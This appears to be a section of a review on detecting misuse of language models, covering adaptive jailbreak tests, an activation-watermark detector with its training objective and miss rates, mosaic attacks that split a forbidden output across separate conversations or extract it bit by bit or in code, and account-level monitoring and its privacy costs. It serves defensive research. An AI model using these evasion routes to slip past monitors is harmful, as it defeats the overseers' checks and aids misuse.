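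For most kinds of misuse, the first flag should therefore lead only to closer review. It usually makes sense to automate that review, because a person would need 200 hours to check 2,400 flags at five minutes each. Automation would also spare nearly 2,400 harmless users from having a stranger read their conversations.

If the review finds a sensitive request with a plausible innocent purpose, a narrower answer is often better than a refusal. TRACE, the text defence that Miah and colleagues built, already gives limited answers at medium risk. For a phishing request, the model could explain the warning signs and write a clearly marked training example from an invented bank, which a trainer could still use. A fraudster could add a real bank and remove the marking by hand, so the narrower answer gives them less help but doesn't prevent the fraud. Refusal makes sense when the answer would be dangerous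 whoever received it, or when the conversation shows that the user wants to deceive a real person.

### Defences tested against attackers who know about them

Attackers who know of a detector can often change an attack so that the detector misses it and the model still gives a harmful answer. Many tests can't measure this because they use attacks collected beforehand. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li instead had a model play the attacker in 21 scenarios, reading the defender's responses and changing its approach between rounds. In the first round alone, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time, so a single-round test would have made the defenders look almost perfectly safe.

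Few activation detectors have been tested against attackers who adapt to them. *TrajGuard* lists attackers with full access to the model and the defence as an open problem. It also says that specialised fields such as medicine and law may require recalibration. He et al. tested their probe mainly against attacks that did not adapt to it. However, when Derya and Sunar re-examined JBShield, they attacked their replacement detector with full knowledge of how it worked.

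*Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector designed to work against attackers who know everything about it except a secret key. An ordinary probe reads a direction that the model already uses, and an attacker with a similar model may be able to find it. Aremu and colleagues instead used the key to generate a random direction **w**, and trained the model to move its activations toward **w** when it writes a harmful answer. An attacker who practises on a copy with another key is therefore practising against a different detector.

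During training, the cosine cₜ measures how closely the activation at token t points along **w**. For each token, training reduces

Kₜ − λrₜcₜ for harmful answers

Kₜ + λrₜcₜ for harmless answers

Kₜ measures how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Its purpose is to keep the model writing much as before. The number λ sets the strength of the watermark. The weight rₜ rises from 0, where the harmful content begins, to 1 at the end of the answer. In use, the detector averages the cosines over the answer and flags the answer if the average exceeds a threshold.

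The researchers tested a watermarked version of Qwen2.5 7B with four methods of generating jailbreaks. They kept only attacks that produced harmful answers and set each detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. The watermark missed between 34% and 68% of the harmful answers, depending on the method, and 54% on average. The average was 64% for an ordinary activation probe, 66% for Qwen3Guard and 76% for Llama Guard 3. Against one method, however, the ordinary probe did better, missing 33% compared with the watermark's 46%.

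Aremu and colleagues also tried attacks developed against one key on detectors with other keys. Fewer got through, but some did, apparently because certain harmful answers produce a weak watermark with any key. Attacks developed on a different model, Mistral 7B, had reported success rates between 0.2% and 13%. These rates are probably shares of all attempts, including those that never produced a harmful answer. For two of the four methods, the rates were at most 0.5%. If the detector had missed that small a share of harmful answers at a 1% false positive rate, its AUC would have been at least 0.98, but the reported AUCs were 0.95 and 0.93.

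The watermark also makes the model worse at some ordinary tasks. The model's score on a test of school mathematics problems fell from 84% to 77%, although most other scores changed by two points or less. The researchers don't prove that no better attack exists, and they exclude attackers who can read the activations. They tested only single-prompt jailbreaks, so it is unknown whether the watermark would appear when a model reaches a harmful answer over ten ordinary-looking turns.

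A narrower version worked much better. The researchers taught the model secrets about 20 invented people, gave each person a separate direction, and detected about 80% of requests for a secret with a false positive rate of 0.01%. At those rates, 100,000 conversations containing 10 attacks would produce about 8 correct flags and 10 false ones. But the operator must know in advance which facts to protect, and a multi-step jailbreak often combines harmless, public facts.

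A less direct test concerns attackers who retrain the monitored model to converse in a code. A probe that He and colleagues trained on the original model had an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 after such retraining, but only 0.61 to 0.64 before it, when the model couldn't read the code. The probe therefore worked on the changed model, but it could detect harm only in text that the model understood.

### Parts from separate conversations

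An activation trace covers one conversation. If the phisher asks about bank notices on Monday, urgency on Tuesday and links on Wednesday, each in a new conversation, the model computes Wednesday's activations without the earlier questions. Unless the service carries memories between conversations, no probe can use Wednesday's trace to connect the three questions.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, made the general argument behind this problem. They describe a forbidden result w as a structure S that joins permitted parts:

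w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

A filter can check whether each part is permitted, but if the user requests every part in a separate conversation, the filter has neither the other parts nor the structure S. It can't forbid all the parts, because they have ordinary uses and the model would be nearly useless without them. A user who knows S can therefore collect the parts and assemble w without the filter ever receiving a forbidden text.

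They call this a mosaic prompt. Das and Fioretto borrowed the idea but applied it to questions within one conversation, so their results on split requests don't carry over to separate conversations.

Glukhov and colleagues extend the argument to a model that may give only two different answers. A user could let one answer stand for 0 and the other for 1, and extract a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. This assumes that the model can follow the necessary instructions and that the input filter allows them. At eight digits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would also take 8,000 conversations, which an operator could notice from the volume alone.

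Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a filter that reads only the output can't reliably detect forbidden content in coded answers. If a user can have the model encode its output with a rule the filter doesn't know, any permitted text could stand for a forbidden one. They explicitly exclude methods that read a model's internal representations. A probe on the prompt may avoid the problem of coded answers, as in the earlier test with shifted letters, but it doesn't help against a mosaic whose parts come from separate conversations.

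Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the mosaic argument has practical limits. The user must know which parts to request and how they fit together. The danger is greatest when the parts are hard to produce and easy to combine. A fraudster who can already plan the phishing message gains little from three explanations, but someone assembling a complicated program might save weeks of work.

### Monitoring accounts

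Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with tools such as access controls and user monitoring. Access controls could let a verified security trainer get material that the model would withhold from an anonymous user. They don't work out user monitoring in detail, but it could involve linking each account's conversations. A service could store the concepts found in each conversation, much as GAVEL does within one, and check whether they form a harmful combination over several weeks.

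Accidental matches accumulate, as they do with GAVEL's long windows. If each of two concepts appears independently in 2% of an ordinary user's conversations, a rule that requires only those two would match about 40% of such users' accounts after 50 conversations. The rule would have to require a rarer combination, such as several specific parts within a few days.

Account records are more useful when a detector has already flagged single conversations. At a false positive rate of 2.4%, a harmless account has about a 0.15% chance of collecting three or more false flags in ten conversations, if the errors are independent. Requiring three flags would therefore remove most false alarms and still catch attackers who keep trying. But the errors are not independent for a security trainer, whose work may trigger the detector every day, so the remaining false alarms would be concentrated on people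 in a few professions. Account-level monitoring also wouldn't catch a mosaic whose parts never trigger a flag.

The privacy risk comes mainly from keeping the records. Someone who asks about an illness in one conversation and a divorce in another may not expect the company to connect them. Storing concepts instead of text reduces what a leak would reveal, but a list with entries for health, money and politics still profiles a person. Aremu and colleagues warn that hidden monitoring can become opaque surveillance and that users may dispute the policies it enforces, so they call for transparency, due process and oversight. A service could keep records only for serious kinds of misuse, delete them after a short period, tell users about the monitoring, and let them appeal before it closes an account.

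An attacker can still open several accounts or take the parts to different companies. Glukhov and colleagues compare their argument to a loophole in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, where several robots each do something that seems innocent and together poison a person. To detect an attack split between companies, the companies would have to share user records, which would reduce privacy much further. Shared records would still miss any part that the attacker produced with a model on their own computer.
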